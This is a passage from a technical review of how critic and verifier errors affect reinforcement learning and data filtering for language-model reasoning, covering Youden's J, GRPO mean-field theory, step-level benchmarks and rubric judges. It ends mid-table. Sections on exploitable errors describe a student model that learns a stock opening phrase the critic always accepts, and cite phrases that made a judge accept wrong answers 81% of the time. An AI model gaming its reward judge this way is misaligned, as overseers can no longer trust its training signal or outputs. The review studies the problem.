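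J is the critic's acceptance rate for right responses minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Statisticians call it Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect critic, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often.

If a fraction p of the responses in a GRPO group are correct, the expected average reward is a + J·p. Subtracting this from each response's expected reward, a + J·r, leaves J·(r − p), which is J times the signal from a perfect critic. The constant a cancels because it raises every expected reward by the same amount.

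For example, if a critic accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, J is 0.7. Right responses get 0.9 on average and wrong ones get 0.2. If half the group is right, the group average is 0.55, so right responses are on average 0.35 above it and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect critic, both differences would be 0.5.

The critic's mistakes also change the standard deviation by which GRPO then divides. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the signal shrinks by J times the ratio of the true rewards' standard deviation to the noisy rewards'. In the half-right group, this factor is still 0.70. On a problem the student solves only 5% of the time, it is 0.36, because false accepts then cause most of the variation in rewards. So in reinforcement learning, too, the same critic is less useful on hard problems. (It also loses force on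 very easy ones. The factor is 0.45 when the student is right 95% of the time.)

When a critic judges individual steps, J depends on how its verdicts are combined into a reward. The critic in the filtering example has a J of 0.75 on single steps. If a ten-step trace gets a reward of 1 only when every step passes, that critic rejects 40% of flawless traces and, in the 5% column, passes 10% of flawed ones. Its J on whole traces is therefore about 0.5.

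### The mean-field prediction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict the course of a whole training run. Their model is a mean-field one, meaning that it replaces random sampling with its average, as if every group were infinitely large. For a given problem, let w be the probability that the student's response is wrong. In the simplest version, w changes over training time t according to

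dw/dt = −η · (J/s) · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

| J | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Wrong responses die out and accuracy approaches 100% |
| Exactly 0 | Accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall |
| Below 0 | Wrong responses take over and accuracy approaches 0% |

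Rad and colleagues describe the effect of critic errors when J is above zero as "rate, not fate", meaning that a noisier critic slows the student's training but doesn't change the final result. At J = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps.

The equation also predicts that, at a given J, the student's learning speed depends on the mix of false accepts and false rejects, because the mix affects s. Suppose J = 0.3 and the student is right 13% of the time. Then s is 0.44 if the critic only makes false accepts (accepting 70% of wrong responses) and 0.19 if it only makes false rejects (rejecting 70% of right responses), so the student should learn more than twice as fast with the second critic. Rad and colleagues' own short training runs came out in this order, though by a small margin. Real groups are finite, which works against the second critic. It would accept no response in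 about 73% of groups of eight, and the student would learn nothing from those groups.

Late in training, the equation predicts the opposite order. Once most responses are right, false rejects cause most of the variation in reward. The error then shrinks as 1/t if the critic makes false rejects and as 1/t² if it makes none.

The "rate, not fate" result holds only if training runs long enough and leaves out the KL penalty, a penalty for moving away from the original model that many developers add. In Rad and colleagues' model, training with this penalty settles where the penalty balances the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for J between 0 and 1, the student still ends up better than it started but worse than it would with a perfect critic, a gap that more training doesn't close.

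Experiments also give reasons for doubt. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes an experiment in which the accuracy gap remained despite many more samples per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), wrong programs that passed weak tests mostly persisted without spreading.

The theory also predicts that if the student never solves a problem, w stays at 1 whatever the critic does, because there is no right response to reinforce. Among the approaches that count as right, it predicts that the one that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others. If the reward checks only final answers, that approach could be a flawed trace like Tyrion's.

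### J for published critics

Agrawal and colleagues report how often several critics accept correct steps and catch wrong ones on PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors. The table below shows J calculated from three of these results. The last two columns show the results of the filtering calculation for a set of ten-step traces in which 5% of all steps are wrong and 60% of traces have no wrong steps before filtering.

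| Critic | False accepts | False rejects | J | Kept traces that are flawless | Flawless traces thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 17% | 0.41 | 77% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69% | 5% | 0.26 | 69% | 38% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26% | 48% | 0.26 | 77% | 99.8% |

All three values of J are positive, so the mean-field model predicts that a student rewarded for individual steps would improve under any of these critics. As filters for whole traces, they would do much worse than the critic in the worked example, which raised the share of flawless traces to 90%. PRMBench is meant to be challenging, so the critics may have lower error rates on a student's ordinary mistakes.

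J alone is a poor guide to choosing a filter. The Qwen model and GenPRM have the same J, but the Qwen model passes more than two-thirds of wrong steps, while GenPRM rejects almost half of the sound ones and would leave hardly any data. GPT-4o has a much higher J than GenPRM, yet their filtered data would be about equally pure, because (1 − b)/a is about 2 for both.

Error rates differ when the critic judges whole answers. El Mansouri and colleagues measured 2.0% false accepts and 39.2% false rejects for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which gives a J of 0.59. However, they made the wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones, and a student's real mistakes may be harder to spot.

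### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that errors are independent from one verdict to the next, but critics tend to repeat their mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 competition problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. When judges share errors like this, taking a majority vote among them can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct.

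Suppose a quarter of wrong answers each fool a judge 80% of the time and the rest never do. A single judge then has a false-accept rate of 20%, but a large panel voting by majority accepts all the answers that can fool a judge, so its rate is 25%. If each judge accepts any given right answer 95% of the time, the panel accepts practically all right answers, but that gain is too small to offset the extra false accepts.

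Repeated mistakes can also make J negative on some problems while its average stays positive. If every sound solution to a problem uses the theorem that *LeanPRM* mistranslated, and the translation makes the same mistake each time, the false-reject rate on that problem is 100%. J is then zero at best, and negative if any wrong solution passes. Since the mean-field equation describes one problem at a time, a good average J does not help on that problem.

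Error rates also vary with the problem and with the model that wrote the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right answer, its J on Qwen3-32B's answers would be only 0.17. Weaker models often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models' mistakes tended to occur in consistent arguments. The study compared different models rather than following one student through training, but a student may similarly become harder to judge as it improves.

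Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that false rejects also rose with difficulty, from 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. One cause was that judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a judge that solved it incorrectly could reject a right answer. The filtering example assumed that the critic's error rates stay fixed as problems get harder, so it probably understates how much good data the filter loses.

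The most serious failure occurs when the student can influence the critic's verdict. Suppose a critic passes every response that opens with a certain phrase, and 16% of other wrong responses. If one response in twenty opens with the phrase, the false-accept rate is about 20%. With 10% false rejects, J is 0.7 and the mean-field equation predicts steady learning.

But a response with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while a right response without it gets about 0.9 on average. If the student uses the phrase often enough for training to reinforce it, the phrase can become more common. Once every response opens with it, the critic accepts everything, J is 0 and the reward no longer favours right answers. The error rates measured before training would not have revealed this problem. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for such exploitable errors the largest gap in this research.

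## Benchmarks: how often critics misjudge steps

The calculations above depend on critics' error rates, and most published rates come from benchmarks. A step-level benchmark is a fixed set of solutions in which people have marked the wrong steps. Researchers run a critic on these solutions and compare its labels with the human marks.

### How ProcessBench scores a critic

*ProcessBench* tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions, 400 to grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 1,000 to problems from each of MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues started with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. Three experts did the same task on each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if needed, until three agreed.

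In one problem, the task is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution's first two steps correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). The fourth correctly rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°, and the fifth gives the answer as 28 instead of 152. A critic gets credit only for naming the third step, so naming the fourth scores no better than finding no error.

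Each critic gets two accuracy scores: the share of flawed solutions in which it correctly locates the error, and the share of sound solutions it accepts as correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

The second accuracy gives the false-reject rate for whole solutions directly. The first doesn't give the false-accept rate exactly, because its misses include flawed solutions that the critic rejected at the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls this "inaccurate step identification". This error does no harm if developers drop the whole trace, but if they keep everything before the flagged step, a critic that flags too late leaves wrong steps in the training data.

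The table gives both accuracies for the easiest and hardest sets, as reported by Zheng and colleagues and in a later study by the Qwen team (Zhang and colleagues).

| Critic | GSM8K: first errors found / sound solutions passed (%) | Omni-MATH: first errors found / sound solutions passed (%) | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 89 / 98 | 75 / 92 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 79 / 98 | 65 / 79 | 78.3 |
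| QwQ-32B-Preview | 82 / 95 | 56 / 68 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70 / 91 | 45 / 66 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 63 / 97 | 37 / 91 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 8 / 100 | 1 / 98 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44 / 6 | 32 / 1 | 5.1 |

The last two critics have similar F1 scores, but the Qwen coder model passes nearly everything and the Llama model objects to nearly everything. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, higher up, differ in the same way but by less. Their F1 scores on Omni-MATH are almost the same (53.5 and 52.2), but GPT-4o rejects 34% of the sound solutions and Qwen2.5-72B only 9%. A developer who needs to keep good traces would do better with Qwen2.5-72B, even though it finds fewer of the errors.

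OpenAI found this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs in code. When the developers pushed it to list more problems, it caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. With a PRM, the balance depends on the score below which a step counts as wrong, and a cutoff tuned on easy problems can work badly on hard ones. For two PRMs from Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K, the easier benchmark. On OlympiadBench, the larger PRM then passed only 32% of sound solutions. A cutoff chosen for OlympiadBench raised that to 48%, and the model also found slightly more errors.

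Scores also depend on how the critic is run. The table's scores for open general-purpose models come from a vote over eight attempts. With a single attempt, QwQ's F1 on GSM8K falls from 88 to 71. Zheng and colleagues used one short prompt with no list of criteria, so a rubric might also change the scores.

All of these critics date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones do better. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic that reasons about each step and writes a short program to check it. It beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on *ProcessBench* when it combined several attempts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that critics trained without human labels were up to 15 points more accurate than a judge built on the same 14-billion-parameter model.

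### Benchmarks that label every step

*ProcessBench* stops at the first error, so it gives no error rate per step. PRMBench (2025) labels every step. According to *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), PRMBench was made by having a language model insert errors into fully correct solutions from PRM800K and having people check the result. This makes labeling convenient because the position of the error is known in advance, but inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make by themselves.

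A critic that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. GenPRM-7B does very well on ProcessBench, but it marked 48% of the correct steps as wrong in the PRMBench figures that Agrawal and colleagues reported.

*Hard2Verify* uses natural errors from stronger models. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked 42% of the steps as wrong. Claude got more than half of its steps right but produced four fully correct solutions out of 72.

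The published scores are the arithmetic mean A and the harmonic mean F of the critic's accuracy on sound steps and its accuracy on wrong steps. The two accuracies are A ± √(A(A − F)), but the formula doesn't determine which accuracy belongs to which kind of step. Pandit and colleagues found that weak critics passed nearly every step, so the larger error in the table is assumed to be false acceptance. This assumption is less certain for GPT-5 and Gemini, whose two rates are closer together.

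| Critic | Wrong steps passed | Sound steps failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33% | 5% | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 85% | 3% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78% | 11% | 0.12 |

Filtering these steps with GPT-5 would raise the share of sound ones from 58% to 86%. Filtering with GPT-4.1 would raise it only to 61%, which is hardly worth the cost of running the model. Models have become much better at mathematics since these scores came out in October 2025, so today's best critics probably make fewer mistakes on the same steps.

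Two features of the benchmark affect how the rates apply to training. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even when its own logic is fine. A critic that misses the original mistake is then likely to pass a run of wrong steps, so its errors aren't independent, although the filtering calculation assumed they were. GPT-5 also judged some of its own solutions.

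Finding the exact step was harder than judging the solution. GPT-5's mean accuracy was 90% when it only had to be right about whether a solution contained any error, but 71% when it had to name the first one. (The prompts differed, which may explain part of the gap.)

### Outside mathematics

Nearly all of this evidence is about mathematics. MR-Ben, an older benchmark that Pandit and colleagues list, takes some of its questions from MMLU, an exam-style test of many subjects, and *AudioProcessBench* covers reasoning about sound recordings. Research work looks harder to judge. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes tests in which language-model judges scored below 55% accuracy and were weakest at checking evidence. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects, so it can't be used in the calculations above.

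The evidence on whole answers is broader. The study by Zhou and colleagues included 1,196 questions on college-level subjects and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language, and the main patterns matched those in mathematics. This makes it more plausible that step critics also behave similarly in other fields, but these results don't measure step errors.

### Labels from people, continuations and critics

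Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the three sources of PRM labels, given earlier as average scores, is more informative with the two accuracies shown separately. Each cell gives the percentage of first errors found and the percentage of sound solutions passed.

| Source of the PRM's training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (860,000 solutions) | 62 / 91 | 35 / 72 | 13 / 41 | 12 / 54 |
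| Language-model critic (same solutions) | 44 / 99 | 34 / 95 | 25 / 97 | 22 / 95 |
| People (264,000 examples) | 53 / 95 | 48 / 90 | 36 / 87 | 30 / 86 |

The PRM trained on labels from continuations does best on grade-school problems, but on olympiad problems it rejects about half of the sound solutions and still finds few errors. The PRM trained on the critic's labels rarely rejects sound work but finds only about a quarter of the olympiad errors. The PRM trained on human labels does best on the three harder sets, although people had labelled only MATH problems. These error rates are for the trained PRMs, which add their own mistakes to those in their labels.

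About 20% of the human labels in PRM800K are wrong, according to Gupta and Joshi, who take the figure from the paper that introduced GRPO. If that's right, it's surprising how well PRM800K works. One possible reason is that scattered human errors partly cancel out over a large dataset, whereas an automatic method that misjudges the same kind of step every time teaches the PRM to misjudge it too.

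The 20% also matters when researchers use PRM800K to grade other labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that labels from continuations agreed with the human labels on only 61% to 67% of its test data. But if a fifth of the human labels are wrong at random, a perfect labeller would agree with them only 80% of the time, and an agreement of 65% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 75%.

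### Why a repaired step gets a good label

The cosine problem shows how the repairs mentioned earlier produce wrong labels. A second model that continues from the false third step may find that cos 208° is negative while cos(−28°) is positive, go back, and use 360° − 208° = 152° to get the right answer. The labelling program checks only the final answer, so it credits the third step.

Under the usual rule, a step passes if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer, so a wrong step can pass even if continuations rarely repair the mistake. If a continuation repairs it and reaches the right answer with probability r, the wrong step passes with probability 1 − (1 − r)⁸, which is 57% when r is 10% and 83% when r is 20%.

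A sound step gets a bad label if all eight continuations from it fail. On a problem so hard that each continuation succeeds only 10% of the time, this happens in 43% of cases.

A stricter rule passes fewer wrong steps but fails more sound ones. Requiring four successes out of eight instead of one would cut the pass rate of the wrong step from 83% to 6% when r is 20%. But a sound step whose continuations succeed half the time would fail 36% of the time, up from 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues tried cutoffs from one to seven successes and found that the strictest produced the worst PRMs, so they recommend the lenient rule.

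*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checked this account by labelling *ProcessBench* solutions with continuations from four small open models. Labels that placed the error too early were usually on problems that the continuing model rarely solved. When a stronger Qwen model placed the error too late, it was usually on a problem the model could solve. These late labels were mostly close to the true error, probably because the model can correct one mistake but fails after a few more.

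This means a stronger model doesn't necessarily give better labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, labels based on continuations from a general 14-billion-parameter model matched the human labels 61% of the time, while those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model matched 66%. When a judge model discounted successes that came from correcting the step in question, agreement rose for every model tested, by up to 10 points. This is good evidence that such corrections cause many of the false accepts.

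The problem has probably grown with reasoning models, which constantly revise their own work. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) makes this point and reports that labelling about a million steps, with eight continuations each, took some 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

Labels based on continuations are weakest on traces with a wrong step and a right answer, which an answer key can't catch. *ProcessBench* has 521 of these. Zhang and colleagues report that most open PRMs find fewer than half of the errors in them, but their averages weight seven GSM8K solutions as heavily as 259 from Omni-MATH. Without GSM8K, their 72-billion-parameter PRM finds 68% of these errors, about the same as the 69% it finds in all flawed solutions. A Qwen PRM trained on the continuation labels of *Math-Shepherd* finds 5%, compared with 10% in all flawed solutions. So a right answer doesn't necessarily make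 a wrong step harder to find, but it does seem to for a PRM whose labels came from final answers.

### Checking against a reference solution

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) gives the critic a worked reference solution. In a single pass, the critic matches each of the student's steps to one or more reference steps, explains its judgement and labels the step. This used less than half as many tokens as labelling with continuations and took about 40% of the time.

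They then compared both kinds of labels with their own hand labels on 56 MATH solutions and 30 from GSM8K. The two kinds had nearly identical accuracy, about 76% on MATH and 87% on GSM8K, but different mistakes. With the reference, the critic recognised most sound steps and was usually right when it called a step wrong. When it erred, it tended to accept wrong steps. The labels from continuations identified most wrong steps but also marked more sound steps as wrong.

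This looks like the reverse of the repair problem. It probably arose because Rizvi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which solved only about a fifth of MATH problems after fine-tuning. A model that weak can't repair many errors and often fails even from a sound step. Ding and colleagues' results fit this explanation.

A trained PRM can inherit the leniency. Rizvi and colleagues' Llama-based PRM accepted 92% of the error-free MATH solutions in *ProcessBench* but found only 6% of the first errors. A version built on a smaller Qwen model found 16%. The method also needs a good worked solution for each problem, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a critic would do without one.

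### Keeping only the labels that agree

Continuations and critics make different mistakes, so one way to clean up the data is to keep only the solutions on which they agree. Of their 860,000 solutions, Zhang and colleagues kept the roughly 40% for which both methods placed the first error at the same step. A PRM trained on these solutions did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all of the critic's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the continuation labels.

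They then applied the filter on a larger scale, to three million examples, and kept 1.5 million. They used these to train the PRMs that averaged 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion). Zhao and colleagues used a similar filter for GenPRM and discarded about 51% of their candidates.

If the critic and the continuations each missed a given error 30% of the time, independently, both would miss it only 9% of the time. The benefit depends on that independence, which is plausible here because the continuations use the answer key and the critic doesn't. But the two methods probably agree less often on hard problems, where both are less reliable, so filtering by agreement is likely to make the dataset easier.

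### Difficulty, the student's strength and trace length

Every critic in the *ProcessBench* table does worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but the gap has several causes. Omni-MATH's problems are harder, their solutions are longer, and Zheng and colleagues left out the weakest solution-writing models for Omni-MATH and the other olympiad set.

Zhou and colleagues used verdicts on whole answers to separate the effect of problem difficulty from that of the strength of the model that wrote the answer. False rejects rose with difficulty, and false accepts rose with the answering model's strength. Difficulty had no consistent effect on false accepts. Of the critiques that rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39% contained a mistake in the critic's own solution.

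At first sight, this doesn't match *ProcessBench*. Qwen2.5-72B passes 97% of sound solutions on GSM8K and still passes 91% on Omni-MATH, but the share of first errors it finds falls from 63% to 37%. The difference may come from the stronger models that wrote the solutions in the harder sets, and from the need to name the exact step, which gets harder as solutions get longer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 37.3 at finding the first error on *Hard2Verify*, against 78.3 on *ProcessBench*, but the causes are again hard to separate because the problems and the models that wrote the solutions both changed.

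Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the two accuracies levelled off at about 65%, however good the critic was. Their strongest critics were models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, so that limit has probably changed since.

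How much a filter can add also depends on the student's strength. On fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points less accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. For the strongest students, filtering added at most about 10 points, because most of their wrong answers passed the filter.

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of trace length on critics' errors. The solutions in *ProcessBench* average between five and nine steps, and even in the olympiad sets fewer than one in ten has 15 or more. Qwen2.5-72B accepts 93% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. If its false alarms were independent across steps, it would wrongly flag just under 1% of sound steps and reject about 36% of sound 50-step traces. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the lengths tested, and real false alarms tend to cluster. *Hard2Verify*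 asked for tidy exam-style proofs, and its solutions are also short, at about nine steps each. Neither benchmark tests a critic on the long, wandering text that a reasoning model writes before its final solution.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several critics might reduce errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families to see how much this helps. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

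If k judges have errors with an average correlation φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.39. The nine judges therefore gave only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Overall, the panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%.

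Some of these "errors" are debatable because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also used RewardBench and found that frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones but shared more of their remaining errors. Using frontier judges from different providers didn't help, as the correlation between their errors was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among Gemini models. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

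None of these tests used reasoning steps. If step critics behave the same way, keeping only the labels on which two similar critics agree would remove fewer errors than Zhang and colleagues' filter, in which one of the two methods used the answer key.

### The student's own changing output

Benchmarks test a critic on a fixed set of solutions written by other models, but during training the critic has to judge the student's solutions, which change as the student learns. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from such fixed sets, and that a process reward model loses accuracy as reinforcement learning goes on if it isn't updated.

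A benchmark can partly account for the student's growing strength by including solutions from stronger models, as *Hard2Verify* does. Phrases that lead the critic to accept wrong work, like the one in the earlier example, are much harder to cover because ordinary solutions rarely contain them. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average.

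Gupta and Joshi say that no one has directly measured how often a student finds such weaknesses as training proceeds. To measure the step errors, researchers would have to collect new traces from the student at several points in training and have people label them. Labeling would take about two and a half hours per solution at the rate for *Hard2Verify*.

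## Comparisons of critics with and without written criteria

The critics tested on *ProcessBench* had no list of the kinds of mistake to look for. Researchers have since run the same critics with and without such a list. A list usually helps a critic catch more bad work, but it often makes the critic reject more good work too. The criteria can also be wrong, which adds a new source of error.

### Where the criteria come from

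Experts can write the criteria, as the database teachers did for each homework assignment. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for general chatbot requests in *RubricBench*. Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The annotators never saw the answers, so they couldn't fit the criteria to the answer they liked. Writing criteria this way takes skilled labour for every request.

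A model can also write criteria by comparing a good answer with a bad one, so that the criteria focus on the differences between them. But the model may pick an answer first and then write criteria to justify its choice. To guard against this, *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the criteria to a second model, which must use them to pick the better answer. If the second model picks wrongly, the first model loses reward during training.

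The third source of rubrics is a model's own past failures. Chen and colleagues call these rubrics "error-inductive". Their advantage is that they describe mistakes some model has made, and they require only a modest number of problems with known answers.

### A rubric built from failed traces

Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) tested this third approach in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, using reasoning traces for software bugs from SWE-bench, competition mathematics from NuminaMath, and chemical engineering questions from a Meta dataset.

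To build the rubric, a language model first shortens each failed trace to the steps that affected the final answer, leaving out abandoned attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, then reads the shortened trace with the problem and the correct solution, and suggests errors that could explain the failure. Each error becomes one rubric item with a short description, a keyword, and notes on how to recognise it in a new trace. This produced 234 items for coding, 250 for mathematics and 296 for chemical engineering.

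The judge evaluates a new trace in two passes. It first picks the keywords that seem relevant, then reads only the items filed under them. If any item applies, the trace fails.

The table compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the rubric on traces it hadn't seen. The counts follow from the published rates and the sizes of the test sets.

| Domain | Wrong traces caught: plain / rubric | Right traces rejected: plain / rubric |
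|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 / 26 of 41 | 0 / 9 of 32 |
| Mathematics | 5 / 19 of 31 | 8 / 41 of 93 |
| Chemical engineering | 80 / 85 of 103 | 23 / 22 of 55 |

The plain judge was very lenient on coding and mathematics. Sanders and colleagues found that it tended to accept any trace that seemed to settle on an answer. The rubric corrected much of this leniency, and J rose in all three domains, from 0.12 to 0.35 in coding, from 0.08 to 0.17 in mathematics and from 0.36 to 0.42 in chemical engineering.

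The rubric's drawback was greatest in mathematics, where it caught 14 more wrong traces than the plain judge but also rejected 33 more right ones. Filtering with the plain judge would keep 111 traces, 77% of them right, while filtering with the rubric would keep 64, 81% of them right. Both judges are of little use as filters here, since 75% of the traces were right before filtering.

In chemical engineering, the rubric raised the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right traces and on wrong ones) only from 67.9% to 71.2%. Sanders and colleagues got about half of that gain without the rubric, reaching 69.7%, by stating in the prompt that the judge was reading only part of the trace.

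The benefit of a rubric also depends on the judge. Sanders and colleagues repeated the test with an open model, Qwen3-235B, which both wrote and applied the rubrics. On coding, it accepted every correct trace without a rubric but rejected 78% of them with one, and its balanced accuracy fell from 63% to 54%. It improved in the other two domains. Rubrics did not help Claude on philosophy and psychology questions.

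All these verdicts apply to whole traces. A rubric item is supposed to describe an error serious enough to make the final answer wrong, and Sanders and colleagues counted a trace as right if its final answer was right. By that standard, Tyrion's trace is right despite its "2 days in a day", and a judge that failed it would make a false reject. Some of the 41 rejected mathematics traces may therefore contain a real mistake that didn't change the final answer, but there is no way to tell how many without step labels.

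### Why a long list rejects good work

The rule that any match fails the trace is similar to the earlier filter that dropped a trace if the critic rejected any of its steps, except that the errors now accumulate over items. If each item wrongly matches a right trace with probability f, and these mistakes are independent, a list of n items rejects a share

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

of right traces. Even a judge that is wrong about an item only once in 200 times will reject 39% of right traces with a list of 100 items.

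Sanders and colleagues also tested shorter versions of their rubrics, which allows a rough check of the formula. The table compares their chemical engineering results with the formula's predictions, using f = 0.5% because that value fits the results for the shorter rubrics.

| Items in the list | Right traces rejected, formula | Right traces rejected, observed | Wrong traces caught, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
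| 25 | 12% | 13% | 26% |
| 50 | 22% | 25% | 40% |
| 100 | 39% | 35% | 66% |
| 150 | 53% | 47% | 79% |
| 296 | 77% | 40% | 83% |

The formula fits well up to 150 items but badly beyond that. One likely reason is that wrong matches cluster, with an oddly written trace wrongly matching several similar items while most traces wrongly match none. The formula doesn't fit the mathematics and coding results even for short lists. In coding, the 25-item list rejected half of the correct traces, while the full list rejected only 28%. This is hard to explain except as noise, since the test had only 32 correct traces.

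Chance matches also make a list look better at catching errors than it is. A hundred irrelevant items with the same 0.5% rate would "catch" 39% of wrong traces. The useful figure is J, the difference between the last two columns. It grows from 0.13 with 25 items to 0.42 with the full list, so the longer list did help in chemical engineering.

With 100 items, requiring two matches instead of one would cut the formula's false-reject rate from 39% to 9%, but the judge would then pass any wrong trace with a single recognisable error. Sanders and colleagues instead asked the judge to look again and confirm each match. False rejects fell in every domain, from 44% to 22% in mathematics. But the share of wrong mathematics traces caught fell from 61% to 13%, and balanced accuracy dropped in all three domains. The judge was apparently no better at confirming matches than at finding them.

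### Training a student on the rubric judge's verdicts

Sanders and colleagues then used the rubric judge as a reward for Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model. After a short round of SFT, they trained the model on 1,400 problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. To keep costs down, they used a smaller judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, with a rubric that Claude had built from 200 of Qwen3-4B's wrong traces. The reward was 1 if a trace matched no rubric item and 0 otherwise.

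| Reward | Mathematics, right answers (340 problems) | Coding, correct fixes (80 problems) | Coding, patches that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain judge | 10.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Rubric judge | 15.2% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Answer key | 16.1% | not run | not run |

In mathematics, the rubric judge came close to the answer key while using far fewer known answers. It beat the plain judge by about 16 problems out of 340, which is suggestive given that each was run only once. Each score is also the best from any point in training, and that point was chosen using the same problems. In coding, the result was two fixed bugs against none. The increase in patches that ran without an error, from two to 16, is more convincing, but a patch can run without fixing the bug.

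The student's answers became very short during these runs. When Sanders and colleagues penalized very short answers, the student's best mathematics score with the rubric judge rose to about 20%, higher than with the answer key. They report results with this penalty only for the rubric judge, so the comparison isn't fair.

Under the mean-field model, a judge with so many false rejects can train a student nearly as well as an answer key, as long as J is positive. Sanders and colleagues don't give Nova Lite's error rates on the student's traces, so there's no way to check whether this explains their result.

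### Expert rationales and medical guidelines

Medical experts can provide a stronger form of written criteria by writing out the reasoning that a good answer should contain. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedThink-Bench, 500 hard medical questions for which ten experts wrote step-by-step rationales. Twelve models answered the questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored their reasoning with and without the expert rationale, and human experts scored it too.

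| | Range of scores across the twelve models | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.45 to 0.76 | |
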